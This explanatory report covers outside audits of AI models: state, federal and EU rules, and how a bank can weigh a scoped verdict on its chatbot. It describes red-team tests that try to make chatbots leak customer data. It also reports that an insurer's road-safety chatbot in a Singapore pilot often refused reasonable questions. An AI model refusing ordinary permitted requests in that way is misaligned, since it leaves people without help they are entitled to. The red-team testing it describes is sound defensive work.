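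Developers should be able to appeal, but appeals on their own would tend to push scores up, because a company has much more reason to report a question that was unfair to its model than one that its model passed by luck. Index makers can reduce this bias by checking a random sample of passes as well as failures, and by applying each correction to every model, not just the one whose developer complained. They should also publish the outcome of each appeal, with the score before and after.

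### When a result expires

An audit result should have an expiry date, and some events should end it sooner. If auditors can't tell whether a system has changed, Ristea and Mavroudis write, they must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every interaction as one with a system that may be uncertified. Both are expensive. A reasonable compromise is a fixed date plus a short list of triggers for a new audit, or at least a partial one:

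- the developer replaces or retires the snapshot;
- someone changes the system's instructions, filters or tools in a way that could affect the result;
- a serious incident occurs, or researchers publish an attack that the test didn't include;
- the auditor or index maker finds an error that could change the verdict.

Triggers are useful only if someone notices them. A contract can require the developer to announce changes, but the customer then has to trust the developer. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger method, in which secure hardware signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and configuration that produced it. Any change would alter the record. But the developer has to cooperate, and the method needs equipment that AI companies don't yet have at commercial scale.

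An outsider can send the model a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and watch for changes in its answers. This doesn't need the developer's permission, but it can't prove that the model hasn't changed. A dishonest developer that recognised the questions could keep the answers the same.

The bank has less reason to fear deliberate deception, so a simple version could work well. Suppose its chatbot gets 1% of fee questions wrong, and the bank asks it 100 such questions every week. If the bank investigates whenever it finds four or more errors in a week, it can expect about one false alarm a year. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the bank would have a 74% chance of noticing in the first week. It should keep the harness and the judge unchanged, or it won't know whether the model caused an alarm.

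## What do laws and government agreements require?

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States requires developers of frontier models to undergo an outside audit. The first such requirement, in Illinois, takes effect on 1 January 2028. California has chosen to regulate the auditors first, and six companies have made voluntary promises to the White House. In the European Union, a public authority can already evaluate models itself and fine their developers.

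### California starts with the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a registry of auditors. Neither law requires anyone to hire an auditor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, lists several bills that required audits in an early draft, including the state's 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI. None passed with the requirement intact. Business groups objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without agreed procedures or rules of conduct. The committee considered the lack of an established profession the main obstacle to requiring audits, and the two laws try to remove it.

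SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor becomes an IVO and how it can lose that status. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications, metrics and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and reach conclusions without being controlled by the company they assess. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

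Each IVO must also report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods and any changes in governance or funding, but it doesn't have to include findings. An earlier draft would have required IVOs to address whether existing safeguards were adequate for the risks they observed, which would have been more useful to legislators.

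AB 1405 takes effect later but reaches more auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A study of what a model can do, such as METR's measurements of time horizons, probably wouldn't count unless a state law called for it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the text and earlier drafts, shows the main rules on independence:

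- an auditor can't take a job if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity;
- it can't audit anything that it materially designed, developed or operated for the client;
- it can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
- the people doing the audit can't seek or accept employment with the client until they have finished.

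The last rule was stricter in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can apply for a job with the developer days after signing a favourable report. The first rule depends on what "reasonably" means. For instance, the law doesn't settle whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic would disqualify it from a covered audit.

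Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules. That seems sensible for conflicts of interest, which accountants have much more experience handling than AI evaluators do. The exemption is less reassuring about skill, since few accountants know how to bring out a language model's hidden abilities. Their standards do, however, require competence for each engagement.

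The audit report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. These gaps are among the most useful things a reader can learn about, but the auditor has to give the report only to the client, so a bank that wants to see it will have to ask the developer.

### Should a good audit protect a company in court?

SB 813 originally offered developers strong legal protection for passing an audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes how later versions reduced it. Under the first draft about AI, private bodies would have certified models, and certification would have been an affirmative defence. A developer that proved its model was certified at the time of an injury could have escaped liability even if it had been careless. The next version replaced this defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, which an injured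 person could overcome with evidence. Legislators then removed the presumption. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

The presumption might have had less effect than its supporters and opponents expected, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. But it would have kept juries from simply ignoring the certificate, and it might have discouraged some people from suing.

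The best argument for such protection is that it would give companies a reason to get voluntary audits. A thorough audit is expensive, and a company that expects nothing in return may not bother with one. If a certificate made it easier to defend against lawsuits, companies would want one, and the state could raise safety standards by making certificates harder to earn. Developers would also know in advance what the law required, which matters especially to small companies that one unpredictable verdict could bankrupt.

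The argument against giving certified developers legal protection is that injured people would bear the cost of auditors' mistakes. In Gujarat, auditors missed most violations when the polluting plants chose and paid them. If developers could choose among certifiers in the same way, a lenient certifier would be selling legal protection as well as good publicity. A certificate might also have little to do with the harm, for example if an auditor had tested a model for help with biological weapons but the plaintiff was hurt by its medical advice. And a developer would have less reason to act on a danger it discovered after being certified.

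Legislators were probably right to drop the presumption while there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit and nobody routinely repeats auditors' work. A narrower version might be worth considering later. It could cover only the model version and type of harm the auditor examined, and lapse if the developer withheld evidence.

The final wording covers the "use" of AI as well as its development, so a deployer could also point to an audit in its defence. If a customer sued a bank over a wrong answer from its chatbot, a recent audit of the chatbot would help the bank, but the court could still find that the bank had been careless.

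### Illinois, New York and Virginia

In July 2026, Illinois went further than California by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It was the first state to do so and the third to impose safety and transparency duties on these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

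The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The auditor checks whether they have done so and assesses their internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. Most of the criteria come from the developer's own framework, so a developer that promises little will pass more easily. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises.

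The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. But the attorney general's access to the report is also subject to the permitted redactions, so the state may not be able to check whether they hide something important. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

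The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced on 29 July, would deal with redactions better. Each year, a third-party verifier would judge whether the developer's redactions were legitimate and whether its public statements contradicted the verifier's findings. The verifier itself would publish a summary of its report, and the attorney general could inspect the full version. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier without a financial stake in them, and after that they would have to choose one accredited by the state.

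Virginia has so far only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for IVOs was feasible and, if so, whether the state could license them. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects a licensing bill in early 2027. At the end of October it listed only California, Illinois and Virginia as having enacted measures on outside auditors, so New York's proposal was evidently not yet law.

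### Licences and the power to block a model

Proposed federal laws differ on who can be an evaluator and what happens when one finds something alarming. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the law and whether its safety framework was adequate, so a developer could no longer ensure an easy audit by writing a weak framework. The centre could discipline IVOs and refer a developer's violations to the attorney general. A summary of the draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no power to stop a release.

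Anthropic published its own framework for legislation in the same month. It would require regular reviews by an independent evaluator, who could publish nearly anything except confidential information, but it only suggested exploring licensing. Amodei called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models in a piece released alongside the framework.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because its wording was "not precise enough".

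A licensing requirement would keep out incompetent firms and let the government revoke the licences of dishonest ones. But it could also slow the growth of a field that already has too few evaluators, or let officials exclude critics. New York's bill is a reasonable compromise because it would let developers hire unlicensed verifiers for the first few years while the state worked out its criteria.

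The case for making the government go to court is that officials could otherwise block a model for political reasons. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet with the kind of evidence evaluators produce. A warning like METR's in early 2026 about rogue deployments would hardly prove that a catastrophe was imminent, even though a delay would be most useful at that point. A court could instead decide quickly whether the developer had shown that the risk was acceptably low.

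### The White House accord

The federal commitments that already have dates are voluntary. In a June executive order, President Trump asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

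*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team should check the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

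The accord set no deadlines, so the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that by 31 January 2027 the companies "will aim to have" a board committee review compliance. The minimum internal standards for their controls are due the same day.

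A company can therefore meet the audit deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committee will probably meet before the auditors have much to report, and it may review compliance with standards that are only a few days old. Companies face no penalty for missing any of these dates. The deadlines are still useful because journalists can easily check in January whether each company has named an auditor and can ask what the auditor was hired to do.

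Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues that the accord has a bigger gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and certified Anthropic's management system, so it would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the criticism is correct. The accord doesn't stop a developer from hiring the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work. AB 1405 will forbid this for covered audits in California.

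### What the European Union can do itself

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. The Act doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation.

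That expectation comes from a code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to internal testing. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that finds outside testing inconvenient may not search very hard.

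After release, signatories should also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. American law doesn't guarantee evaluators this kind of access.

The European Commission has had its own powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with $3 million for a violation in Illinois.

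The EU depends much less than the American states on auditors that developers choose, because of these powers. But the Commission needs skilled people to use these powers, and an evaluation after release can't prevent harm the model has already done. The think tank interface wants the Commission's AI Office to accredit a network of evaluators, arguing that developers would share information more readily with assessors they trust.

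### Who checks the auditors

In older industries, a certifier usually has to satisfy an accreditation body that it is competent and impartial. International standards set out what each kind of body must do. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard to which Anthropic is certified. A buyer can therefore ask whether a certifier is accredited and what its accreditation covers. But neither standard limits how dangerous a model can be.

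ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, might suit model evaluators better. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid and to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. Few AI tests would easily meet these requirements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

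AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose which standards they apply, such as those from ISO or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They must follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". That exception may cover most audit work on frontier models for some years.

Britain has similar problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that the market for AI assurance was fragmented and its work largely ad hoc. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), identifies quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the main challenges. An accreditation scheme could help with quality and skills, but it can't make developers hand over their records.

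Desai describes an American scheme offered jointly by the AICPA (the accountants' professional body) and a company called AIUC. It combines the established SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which testers repeat every quarter. For most deployers, a recent test of an agent like their own would probably be more useful than a general certificate.

### Harms that the rules miss

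The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss how the most serious risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's audit law for hiring tools as a rule that was apparently too narrow to change much.

Illinois's law is the most open to the criticism that it neglects common harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to commit suicide, or one that overcharged thousands of bank customers, would fall far below that threshold. A law about catastrophes can reasonably leave those cases to other laws, but customers who see "independently audited" on a developer's website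 may assume that the auditor checked for such harms.

The White House accord is the most likely to protect companies more than the public, because a company can advertise that it has hired an auditor before the auditor has found anything. California's laws look better on this point now that a certificate no longer creates a presumption that a company took reasonable care. But they will achieve little unless legislators later require audits or enough customers ask for them. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

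### What deployers have to do

Nearly all these measures concern developers and auditors, so a company that only uses AI models has few new duties.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside checks of developers | Duties for deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Law; IVO criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary | None |
| AB 1405, California | Law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | None required | None directly, but only a registered auditor can do a covered audit |
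| Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Law; audits start on 1 January 2028 | Yearly | None |
| A. 11636, New York | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | Yearly | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Twice a year | None in the audit provisions |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties postponed | Through the code of practice | Human oversight, monitoring and logs for high-risk uses |

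The EU is the main exception. If the bank used AI to decide whether to lend to a person in Europe, that would count as a high-risk use. The bank would have to monitor how the system works, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027. Even then, the company that built the system could generally certify its compliance without an outside auditor.

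A chatbot that only answers questions about fees isn't high-risk. The bank would mainly have to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. None of the measures in the table would require anyone to check whether the chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee, although ordinary consumer law still applies if it quotes the wrong one.

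## How can a deployer act on a verdict of limited scope?

The bank has to decide for itself whether its chatbot is good enough to launch. An audit of the developer's model may help, but the auditors tested one version in one setup, and the bank plans to use another. The bank can split the verdict into parts and compare each part with its own plan to see how much of the verdict still applies.

### The parts of a scoped verdict

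A deployer needs to know which users the testers had in mind, what access the testers had and how confident they are in their verdict, as well as the model version, configuration, use, risk, threshold and date.

| Part | What the verdict should state | A mismatch the bank might find |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The exact model version | The auditors tested July's version, and the bank would get October's |
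| Configuration | Instructions, filters, tools and settings | They tested a chatbot without tools, and the bank's looks up balances |
| Use | The task | They asked about online orders, not bank fees |
| Users | Who will use or attack the system, with what skill and in which languages | They wrote only in English, and a fifth of the bank's customers write in Spanish |
| Risk | The harm that the test concerns | They tried to extract the chatbot's instructions, not customers' data |
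| Threshold | The worst acceptable result, and who chose it | They accepted one success in 100 attacks, and the bank accepts one in 200 |
| Access | What the testers could see and change | They couldn't tell whether the model or a filter had stopped an attack |
| Date | When the tests took place and when the verdict expires | Researchers have since published a new kind of attack |
| Confidence | The statistical uncertainty and any other reason for doubt | They made only 50 attempts |

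Suppose a supplier assures the bank that its chatbot "is secure". The bank can't compare that with anything. After a proper test, the supplier could write this instead:

> The bank's chatbot answers customers' questions about fees and balances. From 16 to 20 November 2026, testers tried 1,000 times to make it show one customer's data to another. They used the model snapshot of 1 October with the bank's instructions, filter and account look-up, and had the same access as a logged-in customer. No attempt succeeded. If customers attack in similar ways, fewer than 0.3% of attacks should succeed (95% confidence), which is below the bank's limit of 0.5%. This verdict expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model or configuration changes.

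A verdict of limited scope is much more useful than "secure", though less comforting. The bank can see, for instance, that nobody tested whether the chatbot quotes the right fees or what a dishonest employee could get out of it.

### From the verdict to a decision

The bank should describe its plan under the same nine headings before it reads the verdict. Otherwise, a manager who is keen to launch may describe the plan to fit the verdict. The bank can then mark where the plan differs from the verdict's scope and ask how much each difference matters.

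Some gaps between the audit's tests and real use favour the bank. If the auditors were skilled attackers and most of the bank's customers are not, real attacks will probably succeed less often than the tested ones. Other gaps make the verdict almost worthless. For example, if the auditors tested the chatbot without account look-up, their results are hardly any evidence about leaks of account data, because the chatbot had no such data to leak.

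The bank can fill a gap with a test or a control. A test shows roughly how often something goes wrong, while a control prevents it or limits the damage. For leaks, the best control is probably ordinary software outside the model that fetches only the logged-in customer's records, so the model never receives another customer's balance and can't reveal it. No such control exists for a misleading explanation of a mortgage, so the bank has to rely on tests and on staff who check the answers.

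Only the developer can fill some of the other gaps, such as how safely it stores customers' messages. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to check that earlier independent audits covered the places where the developer trains and runs its models, included any major changes, and confirmed that the developer had fixed past problems. A customer can ask the same questions about any certificate a developer provides.

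The bank then has four options:

- approve the chatbot, if the verdict and the bank's own tests cover the planned use and the results are within the threshold;
- restrict it, if the remaining gap concerns one function or one group of users that the bank can leave out for now;
- stage the launch, if the main uncertainty is how real customers will behave and a few failures would be tolerable;
- refuse it, if a failure would be serious and the bank can neither measure the risk nor limit it.

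Whoever makes this decision should write down the reasons, set a review date, and list events that would trigger an earlier review. A natural date is the day the developer plans to retire the snapshot, because the bank will need new evidence by then anyway.

### What hospitals learned from a sepsis model

Hospitals have already seen the risk of relying on a supplier's figures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, which makes medical records software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In its own documents, Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. That number is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

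*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

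Epic's figures may have been right for the hospitals where it had tested the model. Michigan had different patients, and the researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic. In a scoped verdict, these would count as changes in the users and the risk. Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital needs to do before it uses such a model, which also supports the case for local work. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before clinical use. Epic also made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point may come too late to help.

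The Michigan team learned all this by comparing the model's scores with what had happened to the patients, without needing to see inside the model. The bank can do something similar before launch if it has kept customers' past questions and its staff's answers. It can put the same questions to the chatbot and have someone who knows the fees compare the answers.

### What bank supervisors expect of bought-in models

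Bank supervisors recommend the same kind of local check. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces guidance from 2011. Under the guidance, a bank should have someone, inside or outside the bank, validate a model it buys, even if the supplier does not share its code, data or methods. The bank should also keep comparing the model's results with real outcomes. Validation normally comes before first use, but if an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that wants to use a model for something new should consider further analysis and check whether its existing controls are enough.

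The guidance also says that the people checking a model need enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get something changed. Many deployers probably find influence the hardest to arrange, because the people who test a chatbot often report to the people who want to launch it.

This is close to the procedure above, but it doesn't cover the bank's chatbot. The guidance excludes agentic AI and generative AI, including chatbots built on language models, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't binding, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance is therefore most useful for local validation of older kinds of model, such as credit scores, and least useful for these newer ones, which are the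 hardest to validate.

In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, began to fill the gap by giving its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A basic program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank may record before launch and after any material change: what the system is and isn't for, who can use it, which data it can access, what it can do, and when a person must review or suspend it. A bank with such a record could compare it with an auditor's verdict in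 about an hour.

This framework isn't binding either, but banks should expect questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions and documents from their umbrella group, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that, under guidance federal regulators proposed in September, banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities.

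### No leaks in 1,000 attempts

In the example verdict, none of the 1,000 attacks succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

For 1,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.3%. The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit of 0.38%, mainly because it allows for error in both directions, while the bank only needs to know how high the rate could be.

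A rate of 0.3% is within the bank's limit of 0.5%. Suppose the chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a month and 1% of them, or 2,000, are attacks. The test is then compatible with up to about six leaks a month on average, and an unlucky month could bring ten. The real number may well be zero, but the test can't show that.

The estimate depends on real attacks resembling the tested ones. If someone posts a working trick online that the testers never tried, it may succeed nearly every time, and the bound would no longer apply. The estimate also counts each hostile conversation as one attempt. If attackers typically try five times per conversation, the figure rises to about 30 leaks a month.

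Whether six leaks are acceptable depends on what each one costs. Suppose the chatbot saves the bank $50,000 a month.

| Average cost of a leak | Cost of six leaks a month | A reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $3,000 | Approve the chatbot and monitor it |
| $5,000 | $30,000 | Start with a small share of customers |
| $50,000 | $300,000 | Launch without account look-up |

These costs should include the customers' losses as well as the bank's. A leaked balance might cost the bank little but reveal to a violent former partner that a customer is saving money to leave. A bank that counts only its own fines and refunds will set its threshold too high. Privacy law may also forbid a leak that would do little harm to anyone.

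If the bank faces *A* attacks a month and would tolerate *L* leaks a month, it needs about 3*A* ÷ *L* test attempts without a success. A limit of one leak a month requires 6,000 attempts, and one a year requires 72,000. Automated testing can run that many, but when so many are needed, it is usually better to restrict what the chatbot can fetch than to keep attacking it.

If one attempt in the 1,000 had succeeded, the upper bound would have been 0.47%, or more than nine leaks a month. The bank would then want to fix the flaw and test again. It couldn't add the new attempts to the 999 that failed, because those tested the configuration before the fix.

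A staged launch limits the damage but doesn't add much evidence about the leak rate. If the bank starts with 5% of its customers, it will see about 100 attacks in the first month and should expect at most 0.3 leaks. Even if none of those attacks causes a leak, they alone would only give an upper bound of 3% on the leak rate, ten times the bound from the test. The bank can, however, learn in that month whether attacks really make up 1% of conversations and whether they look like the ones the testers tried.

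Now suppose the developer replaces the snapshot in January. The 1,000 attempts are evidence about a model the bank no longer uses. The new version may be safer, but the bank doesn't know that yet. If it has time for only 100 attempts before the change, and all of them fail, the upper bound is about 3%, which allows 59 leaks a month. Even at $500 each, they would cost almost $30,000, so a chatbot the bank was right to approve in November would merit only a limited launch in January. The bank can avoid this by saving its attacks and rerunning them all as soon as the developer makes the new version available. It should add some new ones, since the developer may have trained the new model to resist the old ones.

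### Deployers and testers in Singapore

A deployer can also hire someone to do the testing. In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, began a pilot that matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* states that the application had to be in use or close to launch, and that the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. Testers examined the whole application, not just the model.

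The AI Verify Foundation reports that the 17 participating organisations, from ten industries, rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public products for offensive or harmful content. Most used test data specific to the application, and many added attacks or simulations of unusual situations. Deciding what to test took considerable effort, and none had suitable test data ready. The participants were probably keener on testing than most companies, and the foundation wants a market for such tests to develop. Still, most couldn't answer their questions with a general benchmark.

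One deployer, a multinational insurer, had a public chatbot that gave road safety advice based on a public document of about 200 pages. The insurer worried most that bad advice would damage its reputation. The testing firm, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final answers and didn't know which model it used or what filters surrounded it. The chatbot accepted at most 300 characters at a time and stopped answering after ten queries in a row, so the firm had to write special software to question it.

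The AI Verify Foundation's case study describes three sets of test inputs. The firm used 10,000 ordinary questions to check whether the chatbot's answers matched the document and cited the right passage. It used 100,000 questions about safe driving that went beyond the document to see what happened when the chatbot had little or nothing to look up. It also tried 50,000 attacks, designed with the help of models it had trained to imitate the chatbot. AI judges marked nearly all the answers, and the firm calibrated the judges against people.

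Many of the chatbot's apparent errors were refusals. It often declined to answer reasonable questions about safety, which a test limited to harmful answers would have missed. It also frequently made up facts, but the testers found these cases hard to confirm or explain because they couldn't see which passages the chatbot had retrieved. The published case study gives no error rates, so another insurer can use the method but can't tell how well the chatbot did.

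The insurer could presumably have solved the second problem by sharing a log of the retrieved passages. A deployer can usually give testers its own instructions and logs, even though it can't give them the developer's secrets. The foundation recommends testing intermediate steps as well as final answers, and considers this necessary for AI agents.

The work was fairly cheap. The insurer's technical staff spent about 8 hours in meetings, and the testers spent 38 hours on setup, design and analysis. The commercial models used to generate the test cases cost less than £1,000. These figures exclude the testing firm's existing computers, and a pilot may not reflect normal prices. But a bank that expects to save $50,000 a month could easily afford a test on this scale.

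The pilot became a continuing programme on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World* names the testers paired with later applications, such as a public chatbot from the retailer FairPrice Group and AI agents for a property company.

### Ways to misread a verdict

The easiest mistake is to read "not tested" as "safe". A decision-maker who sees five good results and a blank may forget the blank or treat it as a sixth good result. To prevent this, the bank can record the missing result as "unknown" and decide as if the answer were bad until someone finds out. If the risk is minor, the bank may reasonably accept not knowing.

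Another mistake is to use a general index as a pass mark, for example by letting staff use any model with a grade of B or better. Because the grade depends on the index's weights, such a rule could let through a model that leaks data and exclude one whose only weakness is something a simple filter would fix.

People also overestimate what several safeguards achieve together when they multiply the failure rates, which is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If the model resists 99% of attacks and a filter catches 99% of harmful answers, multiplying suggests that one attack in 10,000 gets through. But an attack that disguises its purpose well enough to fool the model may also fool the filter. If the filter misses half of the harmful answers that get past the model, one attack in 200 succeeds, 50 times as many. The bank should therefore test the whole system with every safeguard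 switched on, instead of combining separate results.

An average can hide a group of users for whom the chatbot works badly. Suppose it gets 1% of fee questions wrong overall. If a fifth of the questions are in Spanish, the error rate could be 0.25% in English and 4% in Spanish. The bank would need to test enough Spanish questions to detect the difference.

Finally, a threshold means little if the bank chooses it after seeing the result. A team that has spent a year on a chatbot will find reasons why 0.7% is nearly as good as 0.5%. The team will sometimes be right, but it should have to persuade someone with no stake in the launch.

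### Deployers who can't test much

A small deployer faces fewer attacks, so it can keep the number of leaks low with fewer tests. Suppose a credit union has 3,000 chatbot conversations a month, and 1% of them are attacks. After 100 test attacks without a leak, it can expect less than one leak a month, compared with the bank's six after 1,000. But each customer may be less safe, because an attack on the credit union could be ten times as likely to succeed as one on the bank. And if 500 credit unions buy the same chatbot based on similar tests, they could have more than 400 leaks a month in total.

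Such organisations would do better to share the work. According to Morrison Foerster, the proposed federal guidance would recognise that banks can join a consortium to manage supplier risks, or consider results from consultants and auditors. A joint test could cover the parts all members use, such as the model and the supplier's filter, but each member would still have to check its own price list and settings.

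Even a short test can reveal a common fault. If a chatbot gets 5% of questions wrong, someone who asks it 60 questions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The questions should come from real customers, and a few should have no answer in the chatbot's documents. One person can run the test in an afternoon. A bad result would be a good reason to stop, though a clean one wouldn't show that the chatbot is safe enough to handle account data.

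Free guides can help a small deployer decide what to ask. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes a voluntary starter kit that covers invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. For American community banks, the Treasury Department published a glossary and a risk framework in February, the first two of six planned resources, according to Kuehner-Hebert's *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats earlier advice that its guidance doesn't require community banks to validate their models every year. That saves them work, but a supplier's update can break a chatbot just as easily at a small bank.

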